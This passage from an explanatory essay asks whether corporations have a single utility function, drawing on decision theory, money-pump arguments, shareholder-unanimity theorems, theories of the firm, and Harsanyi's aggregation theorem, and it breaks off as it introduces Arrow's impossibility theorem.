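# Do corporations have a single utility function? Firms as agents with many objectives

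## What the claim says and the ideas it uses

People routinely speak of a company as one decision-maker, as when they say that a carmaker entered a market or a bank turned down a merger. Decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs, desires and choices should fit together, makes this idea precise. If a company is an agent of the kind the theory describes, it has a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. A common objection is that a company has no such function because it consists of many people who want different things.

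A short version of the objection appears on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, in the comments on Eliezer Yudkowsky's short essay *The Virtue of Narrowness* (2007). Yudkowsky argued that a category is useful only if it leaves things out, and he ended by mocking people who call corporations "superintelligent", a comparison that Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* discusses at more length. One reader objected that modern corporations look a good deal like a dangerous AI, since they have a very simple utility function, shareholder value, and tend to maximise it at the expense of other human values. Another reader disagreed, arguing that an AI has a single utility function, whereas a company is a group of intelligences with many complex ones, and that large firms almost never try to maximise shareholder value anyway. One practical consequence raised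 in the thread is that someone might "money pump" a corporation, that is, lead it through a series of trades, each acceptable when offered, that leaves it with what it had at the start but less money.

These comments run together three claims that can fail separately:

- No single utility function describes what a firm does.
- The lack of one makes a firm exploitable.
- AI agents do have a single utility function and so differ in kind from firms.

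A firm might lack a utility function and still be safe from exploitation by traders, for instance because its own rules stop it from buying back what it has just sold. If AI agents also lack a utility function, the objection's contrast between them and firms fails, even if all its claims about firms are true.

### Preferences, and the numbers that stand for them

Decision theory derives utility functions from preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that an agent choosing among a finite set of options has a utility function exactly when its preferences are complete and transitive. Complete means the agent can compare any two options. Transitive means that if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. Such an agent can rank the options from worst to best, with ties allowed, and any numbers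 that are higher for better options and equal for tied ones can serve as its utilities.

Numbers of this sort carry only an order, which makes them useless for gambles. An even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Renumbering the better outcome as 10 leaves the order intact and doubles the average, so a comparison with some other gamble may come out the other way. Companies choose under risk nearly all the time, so a useful account of them needs more. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied it with a list of four conditions, or axioms, on preferences over lotteries, meaning options that yield various prizes with known probabilities:

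- Completeness: for any two options, the agent either ranks one higher or counts them as exactly equal.
- Transitivity: an agent that finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also finds C at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when the agent will receive only a chance of either, with the same probability in both cases and the same third prize otherwise.

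Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function for which ranking lotteries by expected utility gives the same order as the agent's preferences. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. An agent that picks the option with the highest expected utility is an expected-utility maximiser.

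In the encyclopedia's example, someone choosing a holiday likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. To find Bangkok's utility, we offer the person a lottery between the other two cities and vary the odds until they find the lottery exactly as good as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a three-in-four chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 0.75. A coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.5, so this person should choose Bangkok over the coin toss.

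The scale is arbitrary. If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok moves to 4 and no choice changes. Comparing one person's 0.75 with another's requires further assumptions, because their preferences don't fix a common unit. This is a problem for finding a company's utility function by adding up those of its members.

Of the four conditions, continuity is more reasonable than it first looks. People will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though many of them would say they'd refuse any gamble that risked their life for $10. The objection to independence, which the economist Maurice Allais raised in 1953, is harder to answer. In a draw from 100 tickets, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many also prefer $2,500 on 33 tickets to $2,400 on 34, with nothing on the rest. The two problems differ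 only in what 66 of the tickets pay, and within each problem those tickets pay the same under both options. Independence therefore rules out this pair of preferences, and no utility function over sums of money can reproduce it. This means that plenty of sensible individuals fail the test that the forum comment applies to firms.

A firm's preferences may also be incomplete, meaning that it leaves some pairs of options unranked. This differs from ranking them equally, because adding a dollar to one of two equal options makes it preferred, but may not do so if the options are unranked. Whether firms have incomplete preferences depends partly on what a preference is. Many economists take preferences to be nothing more than patterns of choice. A company always does something, even if it only carries on as before, so on this view its preferences are automatically complete. Most philosophers take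 a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. On their view, a board that has never settled how to weigh jobs in one town against pollution in another may have no preference on the matter, whatever the company does.

### A money pump in dollars

Cyclic preferences, which run in a circle, violate Transitivity, and the standard argument against them is that they cost money. Donald Davidson and colleagues published an early version of this argument in 1955, and Johan Gustafsson sets his own example in that year in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). A newly hired academic holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. The dean also has contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C because an extra $500 does not make up for dropping one rank, but prefers C to A because an extra $1,000 makes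 up for dropping two.

The dean charges $20 for each exchange. The academic pays to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. The academic ends up with the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the process.

The victim here is one person with two aims, pay and rank. Their preferences form a loop because they choose by rank when the pay gap is small and by pay when it is large. If they had traded dollars against rank at a fixed rate, they would have ranked the three contracts consistently. Having two aims is therefore not enough to create a loop, and the forum comment's step from "many utility functions" to a money pump needs an extra premise about how a firm combines its aims.

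The pump as described also works only on someone who treats each offer as the last. An academic who knows the dean's plan can reason backwards. Taking B will lead to A with three fees paid, which is worse than C with one fee paid, so the academic accepts the first swap and then stops. Gustafsson grants this and rearranges the offers. In his version, the dean announces three offers in advance. The academic can first pay $20 to keep A for good. An academic who refuses can then exchange A for B for free, and one who refuses that too can exchange A for C, also for free. At the last offer the academic would take C, so the middle offer is in effect a choice between B and C, and the academic would take B. The first offer is therefore in effect a choice between paying $20 to keep A and getting B for free. If the preference for A over B is worth more than $20, the academic pays, even though refusing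 all three offers would have left the academic with A without paying.

Gustafsson constructs arguments of this kind for Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, but only something close to one for Continuity. Each describes a possible sequence of offers that would exploit an agent whose preferences violate the condition. The arguments don't establish whether anyone could make those offers to a real company.

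### Acting "as if"

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem says that if an agent's preferences fit a certain pattern, a utility function can describe them. The agent doesn't need to store or calculate that function. A comment on the LessWrong essay *On expected utility, part 1* says the framework is often "reverse-engineered, not forward-enforced", meaning that an observer watches what the agent does and works out which utility function, if any, would account for it. An investment committee could therefore qualify as an expected-utility maximiser without ever writing down a score. Scoring every project on a spreadsheet wouldn't guarantee that it qualifies, because executives could keep overruling the scores in ways that make its preferences circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

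This weakens one ground for the objection, that a company is made of people. The four axioms apply to preferences at any level, and the whole need not have the same preferences as its parts. The reader who contrasted firms with AIs compared talk of a company's intelligence to applying the physics of quarks to whole atoms and molecules. Someone replied in the same thread that a human mind also consists of many sub-processes and lacks a stable utility function, so having parts cannot be what disqualifies a firm.

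The "as if" reading also applies to AI. Another comment there grants that all AIs have utility functions, but only in the sense that an observer can describe them as having one. The post *What are we assuming about utility functions?* separates several hypotheses that people tend to conflate. Two of them are that the first artificial general intelligence will behave as if it maximises some utility function, and that systems well beyond human level will increasingly do so. A fair comparison has to be between the behaviour of firms and the behaviour of AI systems, because comparing a firm's internal disagreements with an AI's outward behaviour would prejudge the question.

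### Why outcomes need a coarse description

Every company maximises some utility function if outcomes can be whole histories, meaning complete records of everything that happens to the company from its founding to its end, including its own acts. One such function assigns 1 to every history in which the company does exactly what it is disposed to do at every step, and 0 to every other history. The company maximises this function perfectly, even if it swaps contracts in a circle until it goes bankrupt. A falling stone would also maximise a utility function of this kind if its fall counted as a choice. In this sense every firm and every AI has a utility function, but knowing this doesn't help predict what they will do.

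Gustafsson considers the same problem as a possible defence of the academic, who might prefer A minus $20 to B and yet prefer B to "A minus $20 when I could have kept A for free". If outcomes can be described that finely, the loop disappears. Gustafsson answers that without a limit on how finely one divides outcomes, any sequence of choices would count as rational. His limit is to treat two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them, and he argues that it does require indifference to the mere fact of having passed up a free option. Someone who thinks it reasonable to avoid regret may not accept that last step, but some such limit is necessary.

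Descriptions can also be too coarse. A fuel dealer who buys heating oil in summer and sells it in winter would wrongly seem to have circular preferences if the description left out the season. Banning histories altogether is not a solution either. In the LessWrong discussion *I'm no longer sure that I buy dutch book arguments and this*, whose title refers to sets of bets that guarantee a loss, one contributor concludes that a utility function should cover all of time rather than a frozen state. One way to build such a function is to score each step of a history and add up the scores. A company's total profit over its lifetime is a function of this kind, and it has content because most things a company could do would fail to maximise it. The emptiness comes from the freedom to score histories in any way after seeing what the agent did.

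The claim about firms therefore has content only if someone first specifies, independently of the choices under study, which features of an outcome the firm cares about. A person can be asked directly, but a company's answer depends on who gives it. Shareholders own the shares, elect the board of directors and vote on a few large matters such as mergers. The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves major decisions. Managers run the business from day to day and usually know far more about it than shareholders or the board. Economists call the resulting difficulty a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts on behalf of another but has its own aims and better information. If a retailer moves from one supplier to a second, then to a third, then back to the first, and pays a $10,000 switching fee each time, its shareholders may see a $30,000 loss with no benefit, while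 the purchasing manager sees a fair price for finding out which supplier is best.

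## Where a firm's several objectives come from

The retailer's shareholders and its purchasing manager disagreed about whether $30,000 in switching fees had bought anything. The strongest argument for a single objective leaves managers aside. It is that shareholders will agree on the firm's investments however much their tastes differ. The American economist Irving Fisher developed this argument in the early twentieth century. Economists call his result the Fisher separation theorem because it separates a firm's investment decisions from its owners' personal preferences.

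Suppose two people each own half of a firm that can either pay out $1,000 today or invest the money and pay out $1,320 in a year. One owner wants to spend now and the other is saving for retirement. Both can borrow and lend at 10%. The argument then runs as follows:

1. At that interest rate, $1,320 in a year is worth 1,320 ÷ 1.10 = $1,200 today, so investing gives the firm the higher market value.
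2. The saver prefers investing, because half of the later payout is $660, while $500 today would grow to only $550.
3. The spender prefers investing too, because the future $660 will repay a loan of $600 today, and $600 is more than $500.
4. The manager can therefore maximise market value without asking either owner when they want to spend.

Grossman and Stiglitz (1977), in *On Value Maximization and Alternative Objectives of the Firm*, make the general point that if prices stay the same, a rise in the firm's value lets every owner buy more of whatever they like. Under these conditions the forum comment's inference fails, because a single number, market value, ranks the firm's plans as both of its owners would, even though their utility functions differ.

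The conditions are demanding, however. Owners must be able to borrow and lend at the same rate, or to sell their shares for what they are worth. The firm must be too small to affect prices, and its owners must care about it only as a source of money. If the spender can borrow only at 40% and nobody will buy the shares, the spender can borrow $471 against the future $660, so the spender now wants the $500 payout while the saver still wants to invest.

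### Risks that nobody can trade

Fisher's argument extends to an uncertain future if people can trade claims on every possible circumstance. For example, a farm might have two planting plans. Plan A yields $200 if next summer is dry and $50 if it is wet, while plan B yields $50 if dry and $180 if wet. If a claim to $1 in a dry summer costs 40 cents today and a claim to $1 in a wet one costs 50 cents, plan A is worth $105 and plan B is worth $110.

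Even an owner who badly needs money in dry summers should want plan B. Someone who owned the whole farm could sell $130 of the wet-summer income for $65 and spend the proceeds on dry-summer claims, leaving $212.50 in a dry summer and $50 in a wet one. That is at least as good as plan A in both cases. Hart (1979), in *On Shareholder Unanimity in Large Stock Market Economies*, states the general result that the owners of a perfectly competitive firm unanimously want it to maximise profit when markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims of this kind for every contingency. Satterthwaite (1981), in *On the Scope of the Stockholder Unanimity Theorems*, notes that enough different securities would remove a clash between cautious and bold shareholders, even though it looks at first like a political problem for proxy fights to settle.

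Real markets don't offer claims on everything. Hart and Grossman (1979) point out in *A Theory of Competitive Equilibrium in Stock Market Economies* that without a full set of claims, nothing converts profits at different dates and in different circumstances into a single index, so "maximise profit" has no definite meaning. Suppose one of the farm's owners also runs a ranch, which suffers in dry summers, and the other runs a seaside hotel, which suffers in wet ones. The rancher would give 70 cents today for a dollar in a dry summer and 20 cents for a dollar in a wet one. The hotelier's figures are the reverse. The rancher therefore values the whole of plan A at $150 and the whole of plan B at $71, while the hotelier values them at $75 and $136.

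The economist Jacques Drèze proposed a remedy in 1974, and *Shareholder-efficient production plans in a multi-period economy* (Drèze, Lachiri and Minelli, 2007) restates it. The firm averages its shareholders' private valuations, weighted by their shareholdings, and maximises profit at the resulting prices. If the rancher holds 60% of the farm, this rule selects plan A. Compared with plan B, the rancher gains about $47 and the hotelier loses about $24, so the rancher could pay the hotelier $30 and both would be better off than under plan B.

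This looks like a single objective for the firm, but a fragile one. The table applies the rule to the farm, assuming for simplicity that the owners' valuations stay fixed.

| Rancher's share | Unit of measure | Value of a dry-summer dollar | Value of a wet-summer dollar | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Dollars today | 0.50 | 0.40 | 120 | 97 |
| 40% | Dollars today | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105 | 110 |
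| 60% | Dry-summer dollars | 1.00 | 1.57 | 279 | 333 |

If the rancher's share falls to 40%, the farm's objective changes and it switches to plan B, although neither owner's preferences have changed. This matters for the choice between the two best-known rules. Dierker (2012) explains in *The Inefficiency of Price Taking Behavior in Multiperiod Production Economies* that Drèze's rule uses the shares people hold after trading, while Hart and Grossman's uses those of the original owners. The last row changes only the unit. Ventura (1998) shows in *Investment decisions and normalization with incomplete markets* that both rules depend on the good in which shareholders express their valuations, so the lack of a common unit remains a problem. The hotelier places little value on dry-summer money, so measuring in that money inflates the value of everything the hotelier wants.

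Owners can agree even when markets are incomplete. In *Equilibrium Corporate Finance*, Bisin, Gottardi and Ruta (2016) revive a 1983 argument by Louis Makowski that they say later literature mostly ignored. In their model, the firm values each plan at the most that anyone in the economy would pay for it. If there are plenty of other ranchers, the farm would sell for $150 under plan A, and the hotelier's 40% would fetch $60. Keeping those shares under plan B is worth only $54.40 to the hotelier, who should therefore vote for plan A and sell. The result requires small firms and, in its basic form, a ban on short selling (selling shares one doesn't own). Hart also finds that owners agree in incomplete markets when each firm is negligible relative to the economy.

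Shareholders in a large firm may have goals that conflict with maximising its value. Grossman and Stiglitz imagine a sole carmaker that can produce only blue cars or only pink ones. Most buyers prefer blue, so blue maximises the firm's value, but a shareholder who loves pink cars may vote for pink and accept the loss. Hart and Zingales (2017) give a more realistic example in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*. Someone who owns shares in General Motors and also works there may favour high wages over high profit.

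### Owners who care about pollution

Hart and Zingales mainly dispute the assumption that owners care only about money. Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that executives should run a company as its owners wish, which generally means making as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". In his view, owners with social concerns could then spend their profits on good causes. Hart and Zingales accept this argument for charity, where a shareholder can give away a dollar as easily as the company can, but not where the same process produces both profit and harm and nobody can cheaply undo the harm.

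In their example a company can make $150 and cause $60 worth of pollution, or make $100 and cause none. The dirty option has the higher market value, but the clean one is better for society, by $100 to $90. Each shareholder puts a weight λ, between 0 and 1, on the damage, and votes for the clean option if

100 > 150 − 60λ,

that is, if λ is above 5/6. A shareholder with λ = 0.9 counts the dirty option as worth $96 and votes against it. If going clean cost the full $60 in profit, no shareholder would vote for it, which reproduces Friedman's conclusion about charity.

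A company that weighs damage against profit can still have a utility function. "Profit minus 0.9 times damage" ranks options as consistently as profit does, and a sole owner with that weight would run a coherent firm. The difficulty arises when several owners have different weights. In a vote between two options, the median shareholder's weight decides the outcome, so the company acts as if it had that weight.

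But shareholders also decide things by selling their shares. Suppose a bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for all the shares of the clean company, whose market value is $100, and announces that if the bid succeeds, any remaining shareholders will have to sell at a price equivalent to $110. Each small shareholder does better by selling. If the bid succeeds, $120 beats $110, and if it fails, the shareholder can buy back in at $100. One person's shares almost never decide the outcome, so even those who would have voted for the clean option feel little responsibility and sell. The bidder then switches to the dirty option and makes $30. The reverse takeover doesn't happen, because a benefactor who paid $150 for a dirty company and cleaned it up would lose $50.

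Hart and Zingales call this one-way pressure "amoral drift". They grant that it has weakened in the United States, where courts have restricted such bids and companies have adopted defences that in effect force a vote. The example still matters because it shows that knowing what the owners want is not enough to work out what the firm will pursue. The same shareholders, with the same preferences, get a clean company if they vote and a dirty one if they receive a takeover offer.

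The model also assumes that people weigh harm only when they feel responsible for it, and that they feel neither guilt nor satisfaction afterwards. This is contestable, and Hart and Zingales defend it partly with a field experiment in which 10% to 25% of households didn't answer the door after being warned that a fundraiser might visit. It is more certain that some shareholders want things other than money. *The New Corporate Governance* describes a dramatic rise in shareholder engagement on environmental and social issues, sometimes in favour of actions that may lower market value. In a talk based on the earlier paper, Zingales (2019) asked whether the retailer Dick's Sporting Goods should stop selling guns, and whether Marathon Oil should stop burning off unwanted gas, even at a cost to shareholders.

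### Bargains, constraints and contracts

In all these arguments, shareholders have the final word. James March, an American political scientist, dropped that assumption in 1962 when he described the business firm as a political coalition. He and the economist Richard Cyert developed the idea in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). Their coalition includes managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers, each of whom stays only while the terms are good enough. The members bargain over these terms, which cover policy as well as money. Engineers might accept lower salaries in return for a promise that the research budget won't fall below $2 million. Once the promise is in the budget, research spending has become one of the firm's objectives, although the shareholders may have no interest in research for its own sake.

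On this account, a firm has several objectives because it has made several bargains, at different times and with different people, and these bargains may not be consistent with each other. Cyert and March thought that most of the conflict stays unresolved, and they described decision rules that let a firm operate despite it.

Herbert Simon questioned in 1964 whether it makes sense to single out one of an organisation's requirements as its goal. In his example, one person looks for the cheapest diet that supplies enough nutrients, and another looks for the most nutritious diet within a fixed budget. They may well choose the same foods, although cost is the goal for one and a constraint for the other. Likewise, a company that maximises profit subject to a limit on accidents may behave exactly like one that minimises accidents subject to a floor on profit. Simon concluded that the whole set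 of requirements an action must satisfy is a better candidate for the organisation's goal than any one of them.

Simon's view can be reconciled with a utility function. If the requirements are fixed and the firm is content with any option that meets them all, a function that assigns 1 to acceptable options and 0 to the rest describes its preferences. This function is not very informative, because when five factory sites meet every requirement, it doesn't predict which one the firm will choose.

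Many economists thought the extra realism wasn't worth much. In his Nobel lecture, Simon quoted Edward Mason, who in 1952 confessed "a lack of confidence in the marked superiority" of the newer concept of the firm for economic analysis. Mason's doubt is fair when the question is how an industry responds to a tax, but less so when it is whether a particular company has consistent preferences, because the answer may depend on bargains that the simpler theory leaves out.

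In 1976, Michael Jensen and William Meckling described the firm as a legal fiction that serves as a meeting point for contracts among individuals, and they warned against attributing motives to it. In their view, a firm's behaviour, like that of the wheat market, is the outcome of many people pursuing their own ends. If they are right, saying that a firm has many objectives is as mistaken as saying that it has one, although a utility function might still describe its choices.

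Their work also showed that "maximising a firm's value" is ambiguous, and Bisin and colleagues build this ambiguity into their model. Say a company owes its lenders $100 and can choose between two projects. The safe one will bring in $110, and the risky one is equally likely to bring in $180 or $20, an average of $100. Shareholders keep only what remains after the debt is paid, and they can't lose more than they put in. They therefore get $10 from the safe project and an average of $40 from the risky one, at the lenders' expense. A manager who serves the shareholders takes the risky project, even though the safe one would maximise the value of the whole firm. Lenders who foresee this will pay less for the debt.

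### Jensen's case for one measure

In 2001 Jensen criticised the view that managers should balance the interests of everyone with a stake in the company. He objected that nobody can maximise two things at once unless they always move together. If a price cut would add two points of market share and cost $5 million in profit, a manager told to maximise both has no way to decide whether to make it. Jensen proposed that managers instead maximise the long-run market value of the whole firm, debt included, and treat employees and customers well to the extent that this raises the firm's value.

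Jensen is right that consistent trade-offs require some rate of exchange between goals, as the academic's $60 loss in the three-contracts example shows. But that rate doesn't have to come from the stock market, so his argument supports less than he wanted. A company that valued each point of market share at $3 million would make the price cut, because two points would be worth $6 million to it, and it could be just as consistent as a company that maximised market value.

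Jensen gave two arguments that a firm's single measure should be market value. The first is that maximising value makes society as well off as possible when there are no monopolies and no uncompensated harms such as pollution. The second is that managers who answer for many goals can't in practice be held accountable for any of them. Both arguments are about what firms should pursue. Advice to adopt a single measure presupposes that some firms lack one, so it isn't evidence that firms in general behave like a single maximiser.

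A separate argument that firms maximise their value rests on the threat of takeover. If a company strayed far from maximising its value, an outsider could buy it cheaply, change its policies and profit from the increase in value. Grossman and Stiglitz describe this argument but don't accept it as a general account. They cite a class of firms for which they think the evidence against value maximisation is unambiguous. Hart and Zingales add that hostile bids have become rare.

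The law doesn't supply a single objective either, at least in the United States. Fisch and Solomon (2020), in *Should Corporations Have a Purpose?*, find that corporate charters usually state the purpose as any lawful business. They see limited support for the claim that the law requires managers to put shareholders' wealth first, except in takeovers and in deals where managers have a personal interest. They still recommend economic value as the default purpose, a position close to Jensen's, because the people who deal with a company already expect it.

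*Toward a theory of plural business purposes* (2024) rejects the single objective because every legitimate firm also has the purpose of obeying the law, and many have ethical or artistic purposes. Musicians, for example, may form a company to make both money and music. Firms do have several purposes, but this doesn't answer Jensen, because the article deliberately leaves open how a firm should weigh them against each other. Obeying the law requires no such weighing, since a firm can maximise profit among its lawful options. But the musicians have to weigh money against music when a lucrative advertising jingle would take up the month they had set aside for an album.

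### What large companies say and what they pay for

Rajan, Ramella and Zingales (2023), in *What Purpose Do Corporations Purport?*, measured how many goals large companies claim to have. They collected 8,962 readable letters by chief executives or chairmen from the opening pages of annual reports, covering the 120 largest non-financial and 30 largest financial companies in the United States in each year from 1955 to 2020. They labelled 4,500 paragraphs by hand as stating a goal or not, then used those labels to train Google's language model BERT to classify the rest. A second classifier sorted the goal paragraphs into 13 types, such as shareholder value, market share, customers, employees and the environment, with an average precision of 85%.

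In 1955 only a third of the letters stated any goal, and those that did had two on average. By 1980 almost 80% stated a goal, with an average of three. By 2020 every letter did, and the average was about seven. Most of the change came from existing companies adopting new goals. Among letters that stated a goal, the share that mentioned profit or another benefit to shareholders rose from 42% in 1955 to 89% in 1990. Broader social goals spread later, from around 20% of firms in 1980 to 91% in 2020.

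These numbers count mentions of goals. They don't show how much a company values each goal or how much of one it would give up for another. A company that cares only about profit could list seven goals that are all means to profit. The researchers also left out paragraphs that merely celebrated results, although they thought such paragraphs hint at "what enters positively into the firm's utility function". And companies have reasons to announce goals they don't hold. Companies fined by the Environmental Protection Agency were more likely to declare environmental goals afterwards, and companies involved in the opioid scandal announced many kinds of responsible goals after it came to light.

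Pay is a better guide to what boards want from executives. From 2008, when detailed data begin, about 96% of top executives' pay depended on the share price and other financial measures. The proportion of companies that tied pay to any non-financial measure rose from 30% in 2008 to 45% in 2020, but these measures affected only a tiny fraction of total pay. In a shorter account of the study, Rajan and colleagues add that the environmental targets were easy to meet.

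Companies that announced environmental or social goals tended to tie some executive pay to them, while companies that announced a goal for their employees generally didn't. Rajan and colleagues suggest that looking after employees already raises long-term value, so executives with shares have a reason to do it, while environmental goals may conflict with value and need a separate incentive. If so, environmental goals are the best candidates for objectives that firms hold separately from profit. But investors who press a company to announce such a goal may also press it to add a pay target, so the same pattern would appear even if the company didn't mean it. Firms with these goals did score better on process, for instance by starting programmes to measure their environmental impact, but their environmental fines stayed high.

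The researchers' verdict is "enlightened shareholderism tinged with opportunism". They think most companies pursue shareholder value, look after customers and employees largely as a means to it, and sometimes announce goals to escape scrutiny. The study offers less support for Jensen's prediction that firms with many goals would fall behind. Over five to ten years, companies that named shareholder value as a goal grew their sales and assets more slowly than companies that didn't, and did about as well for their shareholders. This is weak evidence against him, because a company that never mentions shareholder value in its letter may still pay its chief executive almost entirely in shares.

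## When several objectives can be combined into one utility function

The musicians who must choose between an album and an advertising jingle have two objectives, but their company can still have one utility function. If they value a week of work on the album at $20,000 in every deal they consider, they can rank all their options by a single number, the money they earn plus $20,000 for each week on the album.

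The same goes for a chemical company that cares about profit and safety and must pick one of three designs for a new plant. Each design's score in the table is its profit minus a fixed amount for every serious injury the company expects. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Design | Profit | Expected injuries | Score at 1 per injury | Score at 4 per injury | Score at 10 per injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
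| Basic | 50 | 5 | 45 | 30 | 0 |
| Standard | 44 | 2 | 42 | 36 | 24 |
| Reinforced | 37 | 1 | 36 | 33 | 27 |

At $4 million per injury, the company picks the standard design, which is neither the most profitable nor the safest but maximises a single quantity, the weighted sum of its two objectives. At $1 million it would pick the basic design, and at $10 million it would pick the reinforced design.

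A company can waste money when its parts trade off money against injuries at different rates. Suppose the manager of the northern plant will spend up to $1 million to prevent an injury, while the manager of the southern plant will spend up to $8 million. The northern manager turns down a $2 million machine guard that would prevent one injury, and the southern manager buys a $7 million sprinkler system that prevents one. If the company had bought the guard instead of the sprinklers, it would have had the same number of injuries and $5 million more. Its actual plan is a dominated strategy, meaning that another available plan does better by the company's own preferences. Each manager has a consistent utility function, but the company doesn't, unless it cares more about injuries in the south.

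A company can have a utility function even if the rate at which it trades one objective for another changes with the outcome. For example, it might give up more profit for safety when profits are high. The academic with three contracts ran into difficulty because the rate at which they traded pay for rank depended on which two contracts the dean was offering.

A company may also have no rate for some comparisons, as with the board that had never settled how to weigh jobs against pollution. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise AI researchers for assuming that people can always weigh their values against each other. They think people usually do so within one role or task, but not across all of them. They propose modelling a decision in three stages: evaluate the options by each value separately, convert the results to a common ranking as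 far as possible, then choose. In the chemical company, engineers estimate injuries, accountants estimate profit, and somebody has to convert both estimates to a common ranking. Where nobody has done so, the company's preferences are incomplete, even if it applies a strict rate to everything else.

### Harsanyi's theorem

If a company's members each have their own rate, the company needs some way to get from theirs to one of its own. The economist John Harsanyi showed what the result must look like if the company is to be consistent. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, was writing about a whole society, but the theorem applies to any group that meets its assumptions:

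- Each member's preferences over lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
- The group's preferences satisfy them too.
- If every member counts two lotteries as equally good, so does the group.

The last assumption is a version of the Pareto condition, the requirement that the group prefer whatever all its members prefer. Given all three, as Mongin (1994) states the result, the group's utility function U must have the form

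U = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b,

where U₁ to Uₙ are the members' utility functions, a₁ to aₙ are fixed weights, and b merely shifts the scale. As stated, the theorem allows a weight to be zero or negative. To get positive weights, one adds that the group prefers an option whenever at least one member prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative.

In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain why such mild assumptions force the group to add its members' utilities. Their proof is about two people and some fruit, but the same steps work for a firm. Suppose Ann and Bob run a software company. Ann cares only about the research budget and Bob only about the sales team, and each of these can be small, medium or large. Each person's utility is 0 for small and 1 for large. For Ann, a medium budget is as good as a 60% chance of a large one and a 40% chance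 of a small one, so its utility is 0.6. For Bob, a medium sales team has a utility of 0.5. The company's utility is 0 when both are small and 1 when both are large. Suppose it is 0.7 when the research budget is large and the sales team is small.

1. Bob doesn't care about research. Both founders are therefore indifferent between a medium research budget for certain and a 60% chance of a large one, if the sales team is small either way. The company must be indifferent too, so it values the medium budget with a small team at 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.
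2. Now compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives both founders a medium result and tails gives both a small one. In the other, heads gives only Ann a medium result and tails gives only Bob one.
3. Each founder has a 50% chance of a medium result in either toss, so both are indifferent, and the company must be as well.
4. The company ranks lotteries by expected utility. The value of "medium for both" must therefore equal the value of "medium for Ann only" plus the value of "medium for Bob only".
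5. The same reasoning with large results shows that "large for Bob only" is worth 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. "Medium for Bob only" is then worth 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and "medium for both" is worth 0.42 + 0.15 = 0.57.

The company's utility function is therefore 0.7 times Ann's plus 0.3 times Bob's.

Step 3 is the most questionable. One coin toss always gives the founders equal results, while the other always leaves one founder with less than the other and perhaps resentful. A company worried about rivalry between its founders might prefer the equal treatment, even though neither founder has any reason to. It would then accept the Pareto condition for outcomes that are certain but reject it for lotteries, which is one of the objections that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list. Another, which the economist Peter Diamond raised in 1967, is to the group's Independence axiom. A manager with one promotion to give and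 two equally good candidates may think it fairer to toss a coin than to pick either outright, but someone who maximises expected utility can't prefer the toss to both of its possible results.

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a LessWrong post about what a benevolent AI should aim at, argues that we should give up intuitions about equality when they conflict with the axioms. That may be good advice for an AI designer, but it isn't evidence about real companies, which may care about fairness whether or not they should.

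The theorem also doesn't fix the weights. The 0.7 in the example was an assumption, and any other number between 0 and 1 would have satisfied the Pareto condition. The founders' scales have no common unit, so "equal weights" has no meaning until someone decides how to compare Ann's scale with Bob's. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, reasoning that an impartial judge should imagine having the same chance of being anyone in the group. A company has little reason to be impartial in this way. Its weights might reflect shareholdings, seniority or bargaining power, and if they change from one decision to the next, no single weighted sum describes all its decisions.

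### Three directors who vote

Boards usually vote rather than add up utilities, and voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking even when every director's preferences are consistent. Suppose three directors must choose among expansion plans A, B and C. From best to worst, the finance director ranks them A, B, C; the operations director B, C, A; and the sales director C, A, B.

Finance and sales prefer A to B, finance and operations prefer B to C, and operations and sales prefer C to A. If the board adopts the majority's preferences, they are cyclical, and no utility function can represent them. The order of voting then decides the outcome. If the board first votes between A and B and then puts the winner against C, it chooses C. If it starts with B and C, it chooses A. A chair who sets the agenda can get any of the three, and an outsider might try to profit from the cycle.

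Harsanyi's theorem implies that a weighted sum would avoid this. Here is one set of utilities that fits the directors' rankings, with equal weights.

| Director | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Operations | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Sales | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

The sum ranks B first, then A, then C. If the finance director gave plan B only 0.2, its total would fall to 1.2 and it would come last, although every vote would stay the same. Unlike a majority vote, the sum depends on how strongly the directors feel.

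One might hope that a cleverer way of voting would solve the problem. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that none can, if it has to work for all possible rankings and meet some modest conditions. Take a group of two or more people, though not infinitely many, and at least three options. Arrow asked for an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns the members' rankings into one for the group, with these properties:

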